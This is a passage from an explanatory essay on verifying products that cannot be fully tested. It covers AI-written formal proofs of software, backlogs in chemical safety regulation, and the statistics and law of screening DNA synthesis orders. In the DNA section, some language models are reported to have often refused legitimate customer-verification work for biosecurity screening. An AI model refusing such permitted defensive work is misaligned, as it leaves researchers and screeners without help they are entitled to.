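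Deliberate attacks break the assumptions more seriously. The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble later use, but attackers look for unusual cases. A program that takes a 64-bit number might fail on exactly one of the roughly 18 billion billion possible inputs. Testers who tried a billion random numbers every second for a year would have less than a 0.2% chance of hitting it, while an attacker who read the code might find it in an afternoon. This is one reason clean test results are weaker evidence of security than of safety from accidents, and it applies to tests of AI models too.

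### Why no general checker exists

Examining a program might work better than trying it out, but no tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is dangerous. The American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved this in his 1951 dissertation. His theorem covers every property of what programs do, rather than how they are written, except properties that all programs share or that none has.

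The proof builds on an older result about the halting problem. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop or run for ever. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the method to itself and then does the opposite of what the method predicts.

No tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will erase the user's disk. Suppose one could. Take any program P and write a new program that first runs P in a sealed environment, where it can't touch the disk, and then erases the disk. The new program erases the disk if and only if P stops, so we could use the tool to determine whether any program stops, which no general method can do.

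The theorem rules out only a tool that gives a correct yes or no for every possible program. It is still possible to know that some software is safe, and a tool can be very useful without handling every case. The Rust compiler, for example, rejects any program that it can't establish is memory-safe. Some of the rejected programs are in fact safe, but programmers put up with this and rewrite the code.

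Cautious tools can have flaws too, though. Faisal reports that, in the same project that turned up the Rust bug, Claude found more than 100 flaws in a part of Linux that checks small programs before the core of the operating system runs them. Those flaws were ordinary mistakes that developers can correct, and Rice's theorem did not make them inevitable.

The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to see that a program that prints "hello" and stops will not erase the disk. The same principle applies to larger programs, but the reasoning is longer.

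### Proving particular programs safe

Formal verification means writing an exact statement of what a program should do, called a specification, and then proving mathematically that the program meets it. The proof covers every input the specification allows, including those no tester would think of. Researchers write these proofs in a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), and a small part of the assistant, called the kernel, checks every step.

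Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for almost everyone. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system designed for high security. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof for its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines. That is about 435 lines of verified code per person per year. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler itself.

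Language models are unusually well suited to writing formal proofs. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter much if a model writes nonsense, because the proof checker's kernel rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Checking a proof is easier than creating one, which here helps the defender. A proof turns a claim about every case into a single object that a machine can check quickly. One of the newer Lean kernels checks all of Mathlib, a mathematical library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds.

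In 2025 the models still needed a lot of help. JetBrains Research found promising results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in March 2025 (Willison, 2025). Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, then new, as able to complete many complex proof steps but still needing a human "project manager".

By July 2026, AI agents could do some expert-level proof work without human help. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan and Kan (2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 on the core of Iris. Iris is a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) in the four core modules on its own, as well as 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries. People had already worked out which lemmas to state, which is a substantial part of the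 job.

The largest project so far used ordinary software not written with proofs in mind. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the company Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a statement about all inputs and had Claude prove it. The work took a few weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that at 239 points where data can enter the libraries, no input under 64 megabytes will cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs below that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered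 them all.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, including some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, while Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) gives a total of a billion. With AI, people no longer have to write the proofs, but the proofs are still long. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read structured text.

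Other teams reported related results within weeks. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof that covers a Linux program's entire execution on x86 processors, which are far more widely used than the RISC-V design in Anthropic's project. The proof applies to the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

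In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents work through the program that runs almost all Python code. The agents have covered 4,071 functions, about 16% of the total, and produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash the program or corrupt its memory.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only what its specification mentions. The 239 results do not rule out other bugs in the libraries, as EconoTimes notes, and a library that never crashes can still return a wrong answer. The proofs also assume a simplified computer that runs one task at a time. OpenNET lists what this leaves out, including hardware faults and faults that arise when several tasks run at once.

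Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes writing the specification and choosing the right model of the system. They work for a verification company, so they stand to benefit from this claim, but the other projects support it. Andrews and Zhang's proofs, for instance, cover every case, but they are about copies of Python's functions that the agents wrote in Lean. Their connection to the real program depends on testing, in which the agents ran the copies and the originals on tens of thousands of inputs. By the rule of three, even if a copy and its original agreed on 30,000 random inputs, they could still differ on 1 input in 10,000.

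The kernel can have flaws too. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), reports that AI agents found errors in Lean's kernel in 2026. The Lean team responded by having Claude write a new kernel and prove it consistent, under close supervision by the researcher Joachim Breitner. That proof rules out programming mistakes in the new kernel but not in the compiler that builds it, so the team also made a version in Rust. An error would now have to get past both versions, and two separate compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run further tests before relying on Lean code written by AI.

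These problems are real but much smaller than the one Brian faced when he had to search a product of 35 million lines for a million bugs. Someone who relies on a verified program has to trust a specification, a model of the computer and a kernel, which are all far smaller than that product and can be used for many programs. This is close to what Anderson suggested, which was to make the critical part small enough to check, and AI has removed much of the cost that made this unattractive. For software with a clear specification, the asymmetry can now reverse, because an attacker gains nothing by searching for a kind of flaw that a proof has correctly ruled out.

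Proofs about software depend on a program being an exact text and on processors following published rules. Nobody has a specification of the human liver, so a chemical company can't prove that a new solvent will never harm one. It has to rely mainly on tests and on what people know about similar substances. If 1,000 animals are exposed to the solvent and none develops a tumour, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Even if people reacted exactly as the animals did, that rate would mean 3,000 tumours among a million exposed people.

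## When products arrive faster than they can be tested: industrial chemicals

Companies keep bringing new chemicals to market while regulators are still assessing older ones. Each year, the backlog of unassessed chemicals grows by the number of new chemicals minus the number of assessments regulators finish. Even if no new chemicals arrived, a regulator that completed 20 full assessments a year would need 2,000 years to clear a backlog of 40,000.

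The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces the main US law on industrial chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). EPA's *How to Access the TSCA Inventory* gives a total of 86,862 chemicals in July 2025, including 42,578 in active commercial use. The status table in EPA's *Ongoing and Completed Chemical Risk Evaluations under TSCA* shows final evaluations for 22 chemicals by October 2026, nearly ten years after the first evaluations began. At that rate, EPA would need about 19,000 years to evaluate every active chemical.

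EPA has no plan to evaluate every active chemical. It picks the ones it has most reason to suspect, and it can go faster under pressure. A court settlement requires it to finish eleven evaluations in 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). By late October it had finished one and published drafts of nine more. Even at eleven a year, evaluating all of the active chemicals would take about 3,900 years.

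The worldwide count is larger and less certain. Wang, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a Global Understanding of Chemical Pollution*, combined 22 inventories from 19 countries and regions and found more than 350,000 registered chemicals. That is almost three times as many as earlier estimates, which mostly covered North America and western Europe. Chemistry World reports that outsiders can't precisely identify more than a third of them, because companies keep the details secret or the substances are too complex to describe. Registered chemicals may also no longer be made, and about half of those in the American inventory are inactive.

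### A queue with real numbers

A company that wants to make or import a new chemical in the United States must first notify EPA, which has 90 days to review the notice. Until 2016 the agency made a risk determination on only about a fifth of these notices. It dropped the others from review, and the companies could sell those chemicals. Congress then required a determination on every notice, which gave the agency roughly five times as much work.

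EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* reports how many notices the agency received and how many reviews it completed each year. The last column below is the running difference between the two.

| Fiscal year | Notices received | Reviews completed | Still waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 (from June 22) | 493 | 35 | 458 |
| 2017 | 450 | 485 | 423 |
| 2018 | 413 | 262 | 574 |
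| 2019 | 202 | 402 | 374 |
| 2020 | 194 | 319 | 249 |
| 2021 | 237 | 184 | 302 |
| 2022 | 229 | 147 | 384 |
| 2023 | 200 | 145 | 439 |
| 2024 | 192 | 216 | 415 |
| 2025 (first half) | 84 | 72 | 427 |

The first row includes cases EPA already had when the law changed. The running total ends at 427, which matches the number of notices EPA listed as pending on April 1, 2025.

The backlog shrank in 2019 and 2020 because companies sent in half as many notices. If they had kept submitting 413 a year, the backlog would have grown to about 680 by the end of 2020. Reviews then slowed by more than half, and the backlog grew again even though few notices were arriving.

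In 2024, EPA had 415 cases in its queue and completed 216. If the queue was steady, Little's law gives an average wait of 415 ÷ 216, or about 1.9 years, against a legal limit of 90 days. The American Chemistry Council, an industry body that wants faster reviews, reported figures consistent with EPA's in January 2026, when it counted 446 pending cases, 307 of which had been under review for at least a year.

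A new chemical can't be sold during this delay, so the delay mostly hurts the company and its customers. Some customers may be waiting for a safer replacement for something they already use. Meanwhile, older chemicals stay on sale, and any harm they do continues.

After EPA evaluates an older chemical, it must still write a rule before anything changes, so these chemicals also face a second queue. The law allows two years for a final rule once an evaluation finds an unreasonable risk. By October 2026, EPA's table showed final rules for only five of the 22 evaluated chemicals. The agency finished evaluating HBCD, a flame retardant, in September 2020 and had not proposed a rule six years later. Faster evaluation alone would mostly lengthen this second queue. The old system produced fewer rules, though. According to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished and What Comes Next* (2026), EPA issued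 just one final, enforceable rule on an existing chemical in TSCA's first 40 years.

Regulators do clear some backlogs. EPA reports that a special team worked through a backlog, built up over four years, of more than 3,000 notifications from companies about possible chemical risks. But the team only had to read the notifications and send them to the right people, which takes far less work than a full evaluation.

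### Why one assessment takes years

A standard cancer study exposes rats to a chemical for two years. It uses at least 400 rats, with 50 or more of each sex at each of three doses and in an untreated group. Preparation, tissue examination and reporting take more time, and a programme that also covers mice commonly costs $2 million to $4 million. At $3 million each, testing every chemical in active commercial use in the United States this way would cost about $128 billion.

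Even 50 animals per group are too few to reveal a rare effect. By the rule of three, if none of 50 develops a tumour, the true rate could still be about 6%. Laboratories compensate by using much higher doses than people normally encounter, so toxicologists have to infer the effects of low doses from the results.

More laboratories could run more studies at once, but each study would take just as long. Some harms also take longer to appear than any practical test could last. Companies began making PFAS, a family of very long-lasting synthetic chemicals, in the 1940s. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026), studies from the past ten years have shown that exposure can have serious effects, including cancer and reduced fertility.

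People are also exposed to many chemicals at once. The 42,578 active American chemicals make about 906 million possible pairs, not counting different doses or combinations of three. Regulators can look only at combinations they have some reason to worry about. EPA's evaluations of five phthalates, chemicals that make plastics flexible, included an analysis of their combined risk. Those evaluations took six years, though the law allows three and a half at most.

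A cheaper approach is to lower the permitted exposure to every chemical by a fixed factor, to allow for combined effects. The European Commission considered such a factor as part of a reform it has since abandoned, according to the European Outdoor Group's *REACH revision not to be continued*.

### PFAS and the untested relative

PFAS repel water and grease and withstand heat, so manufacturers use them in rainwear, cookware, firefighting foam, medical devices and many other products. The auditors estimate that about 10,000 PFAS exist and that companies make and use more than 1,400 of them. Many are still unregulated, and the EU's limits for PFAS in food cover four.

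When a regulator restricts one PFAS, a manufacturer can often switch to a close relative that does the same job and that nobody has tested properly. DuPont, for example, used PFOA to make non-stick plastics, then replaced it with a related chemical sold as GenX. In 2019, about a decade after the switch, the EU listed GenX as a substance of very high concern too. Toxicologists call this "regrettable substitution".

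The backlog of untested chemicals is harder to reduce when companies replace an assessed chemical with a new untested one. If a share *s* of completed assessments leads to such a substitution, the backlog grows by *a* − *b* + *sb* a year, where *a* is the number of other untested chemicals introduced each year and *b* is the number of assessments completed. If every assessment had this effect, *s* would be 1 and assessments would not reduce the backlog at all. In practice *s* must be well below 1, since many assessments lead to no restriction and some substitutes are already well understood.

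Regulators can avoid the problem by restricting the whole family at once. In January 2023, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed doing this for more than 10,000 substances, defined by chemical structure. ChemLinked says the group approach is meant to prevent regrettable substitution.

The EU process for restricting PFAS has been slow by most standards. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) received more than 5,600 comments during consultation, according to *ECHA's update on the REACH restriction on PFAS* (de la Flor Tejero, 2026). Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* reports that the agency's last committee opinion came on November 19, 2026, almost five and a half years after the formal process began. Legislation is expected in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026).

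But the slow process covers many chemicals at once. Counting only the 1,400 PFAS in use, five and a half years is about 255 substances a year, more than a hundred times the rate of EPA's individual evaluations. The two kinds of work aren't equivalent, because nobody has studied each PFAS in depth. The proposal relies on properties they share, chiefly that they or the products they turn into barely break down. Some may well be harmless to health, and a group restriction would lose their benefits unless officials grant an exemption. Much of the five and a half years went into examining uses sector by sector.

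### "No data, no market"

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, came into force in 2007 and made companies responsible for testing. Under its principle of "no data, no market", any firm that makes or imports a chemical has to find out how it behaves and enter the results in a central register (Ranger, 2026, *EU REACH regulation*). A company that wants to sell a chemical has to supply the evidence, whereas under the older American system the regulator had to find grounds for acting.

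In the queue model, this makes *b* depend on *a*. Every new product comes with a company that has to pay for its tests, so testing capacity can grow with the number of products. But the company has an interest in spending little and finding no hazards, and public authorities still have to check the dossiers.

The dossiers have often been incomplete. In 2018, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and its environment agency reported on registrations for chemicals made or imported in quantities of at least 1,000 tonnes a year. About a third failed to meet at least one of the data requirements the agencies checked. Registration therefore doesn't guarantee that a chemical has been well tested, although regulators know more about it than they would without the law.

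The Commission has abandoned a broader reform of REACH. In July 2025 it was still promising a proposal by the end of the year, but its internal review board rejected the first version that September. On April 27, 2026, the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, said that no proposal would follow because companies needed legal certainty. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that the Commission will amend the law's technical annexes instead. It could still ask for more data on chemicals made in small quantities, but a plan to make companies register polymers (the class that includes plastics) appears to have been dropped.

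The EU has continued to restrict chemicals under its existing law. EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) reports that 11 restrictions have been adopted since 2022 and six more are in the final stages. But the auditors found that a third of member states carry out no checks to enforce the PFAS restrictions already in chemicals law.

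### Computer models and cell tests

Cheaper tests could raise *b* far more than extra staff could. Computer models predict a chemical's toxicity from its structure and data on similar chemicals. Other methods expose cells to a chemical and measure how the cells respond.

*Machine Learning of Toxicological Big Data* (Luechtefeld, Marsh and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known measurement of how accurately models predict toxicity. Its models predicted nine health hazards with a balanced accuracy of 80% to 95%, which is the average of the share of toxic chemicals and the share of harmless ones classified correctly. When laboratories repeated the same animal test on the same chemical, the second result matched the first 78% to 96% of the time, depending on the test, so by this measure the models did about as well as a repeat animal test.

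Most of these hazards, such as skin irritation and poisoning from a single dose, show up quickly. The results are much weaker evidence about cancer after decades of exposure, for which there are fewer data to train a model on. The models were also trained on animal tests, so a high score shows that they predict effects in animals, which may differ from those in people.

A model this accurate would be most useful for deciding which chemicals to test first. Suppose 2,000 of 40,000 chemicals are seriously harmful and a model correctly classifies 90% of both the harmful and the harmless ones. It flags 1,800 harmful chemicals and 3,800 harmless ones, which leaves 5,600 for proper study instead of 40,000. It also misclassifies the other 200 harmful chemicals as safe.

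EPA is adopting such methods. It added 13 to its approved list in June 2026, and *EPA Publishes Guidance on Surfactant Reference Values Based on New Approach Methods* (Bergeson, 2026) describes new documents on using them to review new chemicals. The National Law Review reports that the agency measured changes in gene activity to fill gaps in existing studies of o-dichlorobenzene, an older industrial chemical. It then asked outside scientists to review the work because the approach was so new. That evaluation began in December 2019 and didn't reach a full draft until August 2026. Faster toxicity tests don't shorten the other parts of an evaluation, which also has to establish who is exposed and how much, and then go through public comment.

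### How much harm is in the backlog?

Persson, Carney Almroth and colleagues made the broadest case for alarm in *Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* (2022). In the abstract, which TABLE reproduces, they argue that societies produce and release new substances faster than they can assess and monitor them. They recommend producing and releasing less, which in the queue model means lowering *a*.

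EPA's figures support the claim about assessment, but they don't show how much harm the unassessed chemicals do. Most may be harmless at the levels people encounter, and the backlog would grow just as fast if they were.

EPA chose the 22 chemicals it has evaluated because it already suspected them of posing risks, so they are a poor guide to other chemicals. At least 21 of them presented an unreasonable risk in some use, judging by the rules that the agency has issued or is legally required to issue.

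New chemicals are a somewhat better sample, because companies must submit them whether or not anyone suspects harm. Between June 2016 and April 2025, EPA reached 1,801 decisions on notices for new chemicals. It allowed 777 (43%) without restrictions and 1,001 (56%) with them, and it blocked 23 (1.3%), at least until the company supplied more data. A court later overturned nine of the 23. Many of the restrictions reflect missing information rather than known harm. However, companies withdrew another 466 notices, and they may have withdrawn some because they expected EPA to block the chemical.

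These figures suggest that few chemicals are harmful enough to keep off the market altogether, though older ones, which never went through this kind of review, could be worse. But if even 1% of the chemicals in active American use were seriously harmful, there would be about 430 of them, nearly 20 times as many as EPA has evaluated since 2016.

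## Screening dual-use goods: the case of DNA orders

Most of the danger of dual-use goods lies in what the buyer does with them. A toxicologist can find out whether a solvent causes tumours without knowing who will buy it, but a seller who screens orders for dual-use goods has to judge the buyer's intent, which no test of the product can reveal. Farmers and bomb-makers can want the same fertiliser, and security testers and criminals use much the same software. A laboratory developing a vaccine may order a gene from a dangerous virus, and so may someone who wants to recreate that virus.

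Companies that make DNA to order have dealt with this problem for about twenty years. A customer sends in a sequence as a string of letters, each standing for one nucleotide (a building block of DNA), and the company makes the molecule and ships it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* traces screening back to the mid-2000s, when private developers wrote software that companies could use voluntarily. Synthetic DNA is a security concern because it can let a customer make a pathogen without first obtaining a sample, though the customer still needs laboratory skill.

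### How well can anyone judge intent?

Suppose a screener has to sort equal numbers of harmful and harmless orders. Random guessing would get half of them right. How much better the screener can do depends on how different the two groups look, which statisticians measure with the total variation distance, d.

To calculate d, we list everything the screener might see, such as "viral gene, university address, no publications". For each entry, P is the share of harmful orders that look like that, and Q is the share of harmless orders that do. We then add up the differences between P and Q, ignoring minus signs, and halve the total. The result is 0 if the two groups look identical and 1 if they never look alike.

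The best strategy is to guess whichever group more often looks like the order in question. With equal numbers in each group, its accuracy is

½ × Σ max(P, Q)

The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the difference between them. P and Q each add up to 1 over the whole list, so the sum of the larger values is 1 + d, and the best possible accuracy is (1 + d)/2.

With d = 0.1, the best accuracy is 55%, barely better than tossing a coin. Better software or a cleverer expert can't beat this limit with the same information, but more information can raise d. If a company sells only one viral gene, all orders look the same and d is 0. The company could then check whether each buyer has published relevant laboratory work. If 80% of the harmless buyers have done so and only 20% of the harmful ones, d rises to 0.6 and the best accuracy to 80%.

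An extra fact cannot lower d, since the screener can ignore it, but it doesn't help if both groups pass the check equally often. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. If that is right, the sender's job, training and publications were all genuine, and checking them would have revealed nothing.

### False alarms when danger is rare

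Screening an equal mix of dangerous and harmless orders is much easier than screening real companies' orders, almost all of which are harmless. If 10 orders in a million are dangerous, a company that approves everything is right 99.999% of the time but catches none of them. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure, and the share of flagged orders that are dangerous is a more useful one.

If about a million DNA orders include 10 dangerous ones, a screen might catch 95% of the dangerous orders and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones. It would then flag 9.5 dangerous orders on average and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged order in 1,050 would be dangerous.

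Bayes' rule gives the same answer and shows what would help. Before screening, the odds that an order is dangerous are 1 to 99,999. Dangerous orders are 95 times as likely as harmless ones to trigger a flag (95% ÷ 1%), so a flag multiplies those odds by 95, to about 1 to 1,053. Catching all ten dangerous orders would raise the chance that a flag is right only slightly, to about one in 1,000. Cutting wrong flags to 0.1% would raise it to about one in 106. For a flag to be right half the time, the screen could wrongly flag only about one harmless order in 105,000.

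Nobody knows the real base rate. If one order in a million were dangerous, the same screen would produce about 10,500 flags for each true hit, and staff could work for years without seeing one. People who have cleared thousands of harmless orders may also stop looking closely.

A second check on the flagged orders greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose it clears 99% of the harmless customers and stops 80% of the dangerous ones. About 100 false alarms then remain alongside 7.6 true hits, so about one in 14 of the orders still flagged is dangerous. But the two checks together miss 2.4 of the ten dangerous orders, whereas the first alone missed 0.5. Each further check that can clear an order removes more false alarms but also misses more dangerous orders.

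### Moving the threshold

Many screens give each order a score and flag those above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous orders through. The table's second row shows the screen from the example, and the other rows change only the threshold. The calculations assume that the scores of harmless and dangerous orders follow bell curves of equal width, though real scores may not.

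| Harmless orders flagged | Dangerous orders caught | False alarms per million orders | Dangerous orders missed, out of 10 | True hits among flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 99% | 50,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 5,050 |
| 1% | 95% | 10,000 | 0.5 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 81% | 1,000 | 1.9 | 1 in 124 |
| 0.01% | 60% | 100 | 4.0 | 1 in 18 |

A company can therefore cut false alarms from 1% to 0.1% either by using a better screen, which would still catch 95% of dangerous orders, or by raising the threshold, which would make it miss almost four times as many as before. Anyone comparing screening products needs to know how many dangerous orders they miss as well as how many false alarms they raise.

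The right threshold depends on the harm from missing a dangerous order and the cost of a false alarm. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes that checking the customer behind a flagged order costs €100. At that price, the screen in the second row costs about €105,000 per dangerous order caught, assuming reviewers recognise the ones it flags. The screen in the first row raises 40,000 more false alarms and catches 0.4 more dangerous orders, so each additional dangerous order caught costs about €10 million.

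Whether that is worth paying depends on how much harm the dangerous orders would have caused. Most people who placed one would probably fail to do anything with it. If one such order in 1,000 led to a disaster, the cost in the second row would come to about €105 million per disaster prevented. That is very little compared with the cost of a pandemic, but a lot compared with the cost of a local outbreak that doctors could contain.

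### How companies screen DNA orders

*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* describes two parallel kinds of check. The company verifies a customer's identity and basic legitimacy when they open an account, and looks at the shipping and payment details when they place an order. Software compares the ordered sequence with known ones and flags any "sequence of concern", one that could contribute to a pathogen's or toxin's ability to do harm. A flag leads to a follow-up review of who the customer is and what they plan to do.

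An expert may first have to decide whether the match indicates a hazard, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives. If it does, reviewers look for evidence that the customer has a good reason to want the sequence. They search publications, patents and institutional records, among other sources (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*). They may also ask the customer for a grant award or a biosafety approval.

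The software does well on standard tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent developers a set of sequences without telling them which were of concern. All the tools identified more than 95% of the sequences of concern, and their overall accuracy was above 97%, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*. Most of the disagreements involved a single tool, and some arose because developers defined "sequence of concern" differently.

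Screening systems disagree more often about sequences that are hard to classify. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* compared four systems on 1.1 million sequences, including some from controlled pathogens and their uncontrolled relatives. The four agreed on just over 80%. The researchers then worked with specialists on a shared set of rules, which so far covers viruses that could cause a human pandemic, controlled toxins and some important classes of low-risk genes. The systems should disagree on a smaller share of ordinary orders, which contain far fewer borderline cases.

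A 2025 study found that screening tools missed some AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins. Developers then updated the tools. Horvitz (2026) retested them in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* and found four of them effective.

These tests measure how well software recognises sequences, which is only part of the problem. If a vaccine laboratory orders a gene from a controlled virus and the software correctly flags it, the base-rate calculation still counts the flag as a false alarm because the order is harmless. Even if software recognised every sequence correctly, someone would still have to review orders like this one.

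Figures from real orders suggest that a 1% flag rate is realistic. In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026) ran their automated system, SecureDNA, on more than 150,000 sequences from companies in the United States, Europe and China. It matched about 1,300 of them (0.85%) to its database of controlled sequences. At that rate, a million sequences would produce 8,500 flags. A match shows only that a sequence is in the database, and nearly all of the customers would presumably be legitimate.

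### What screening costs

Checking customers costs far more than checking sequences. For gene-length orders, Acelas and colleagues quote published estimates of £0.10 per order for the sequence check and £0.95 for the customer check. For orders that the software flags, the estimates rise to £0.53 and £73. The two customer-check estimates are roughly consistent, since if 1% of orders needed a £73 review, those reviews would add £0.73 to the average cost per order, which is most of the £0.95.

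RAND Europe considers its estimate of €100 per flagged order conservative and notes that some companies report costs of around $20. The range is wide partly because the estimates include different work, which can be anything from a cheap, quick search of public records to a long, more expensive correspondence with a customer about a missing biosafety certificate.

AI could make the search much cheaper. Acelas and colleagues tested five language models on 41 profiles based on real researchers, each paired with an invented order for a protein of concern. The models had to check, for example, whether the customer really worked at the stated institution and whether either appeared on a sanctions list. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to specialist databases, was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for two human experts. The AI-assisted process cost $1.18 per customer, including a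 final human decision, compared with $14.04 for the manual process. Checking the 10,000 flags in the example would therefore cost about $12,000 instead of $140,000.

With only 41 profiles, the experiment can't show that the model is better than the experts, or even equally good. Both human experts co-wrote the paper, and one works for a company that sells compliance software. A more basic limitation is that nobody in the sample was known to want to cause harm. The experiment measured how accurately screeners establish facts about customers, and those facts are only indirect evidence of intent. Still, cheap checks let a company gather more facts about each customer, which is the only way to raise d.

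The researchers had to leave out several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because they often refused the work on biosecurity grounds. The models' safeguards had the same difficulty as the DNA companies, because a request that mentions dangerous pathogens looks suspicious even when it comes from someone trying to prevent their misuse.

### Market coverage and desktop machines

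Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, voluntarily monitor an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis, according to Baum and colleagues. The estimate refers to the volume of DNA, not the number of companies. Screening wouldn't necessarily catch 80% of dangerous orders, since people with bad intentions may not choose the same companies as other customers.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a charitable biosecurity funder, set targets for 2030. They want more than 80% of companies that supply synthetic DNA or desktop synthesisers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. They also want legitimate customers to get DNA cheaply and easily. If 80% of companies screened and 90% of those identified dangerous sequences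 correctly, a dangerous order sent to a randomly chosen company would meet a working screen about 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9).

Desktop (or benchtop) synthesisers print DNA in the customer's laboratory. The manufacturer can check who buys the machine but doesn't ship each piece of DNA, so it can't delay a shipment while an expert reviews the order. Screening has to happen before the machine starts, either on the device or over a network. Baum and colleagues report that most of these machines do no screening.

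False alarms are also harder to deal with on a desktop machine. A DNA company can tolerate a 1% flag rate because its staff resolve the flags. A machine that blocked 1% of harmless jobs, with nobody available to overrule it, would soon annoy its owners. Baum and colleagues designed SecureDNA to ignore any stretch of sequence that also occurs in unregulated organisms, so that it could run without expert review. Laboratories permitted to work on controlled sequences would hold digital certificates that let their jobs through. Whoever issues the certificates would then judge intent, which is otherwise judged at the time of purchase.

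### The law in late 2026

DNA suppliers in the United States began screening orders voluntarily, and the government issued its first guidance in 2010. In April 2024 the White House published a framework that made screening a condition of federal funding for life-science research, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The framework relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. In May 2025 the president ordered agencies to revise or replace it.

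The replacement national policy came on November 5, 2026. It will require anyone who receives federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and desktop synthesisers from approved suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that these suppliers must send orders of 50 or more nucleotides through a NIST-verified screener. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

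The U.S. screening policy takes full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding at once and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Desktop DNA synthesisers will have to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

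The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Two bipartisan bills would go further, but neither is law. One, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require screening by every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

The European Union has no general legal duty to screen DNA orders. The Commission proposed one in 2025 as part of the European Biotech Act. The Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2026), a staff paper sent to the Council in June 2026, still describes the Act as a proposal. The text published by the Council cites differing or absent national rules as part of the problem. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* summarises the main obligations as screening, record-keeping and reporting for a list of "biotechnology products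 of concern". Unlike the American policy, these obligations would apply whether or not the buyer had public funding.

Britain relies on voluntary guidance from October 2024, the government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, which is addressed to everyone who buys or supplies synthetic DNA in the country. A UK government policy paper describes the added biosecurity risk from wider access as possibly "a small increase". Although the guidance is voluntary, people who handle synthetic DNA related to listed pathogens must comply with anti-terrorism legislation of 2001, according to a survey by RAND Europe and DSIT, Britain's science and technology ministry.

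In August 2026, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported that British ministers were considering new legislation. One option would require laboratories to verify that their customers are legitimate and to report concerns to the authorities.

### Objections to stricter rules

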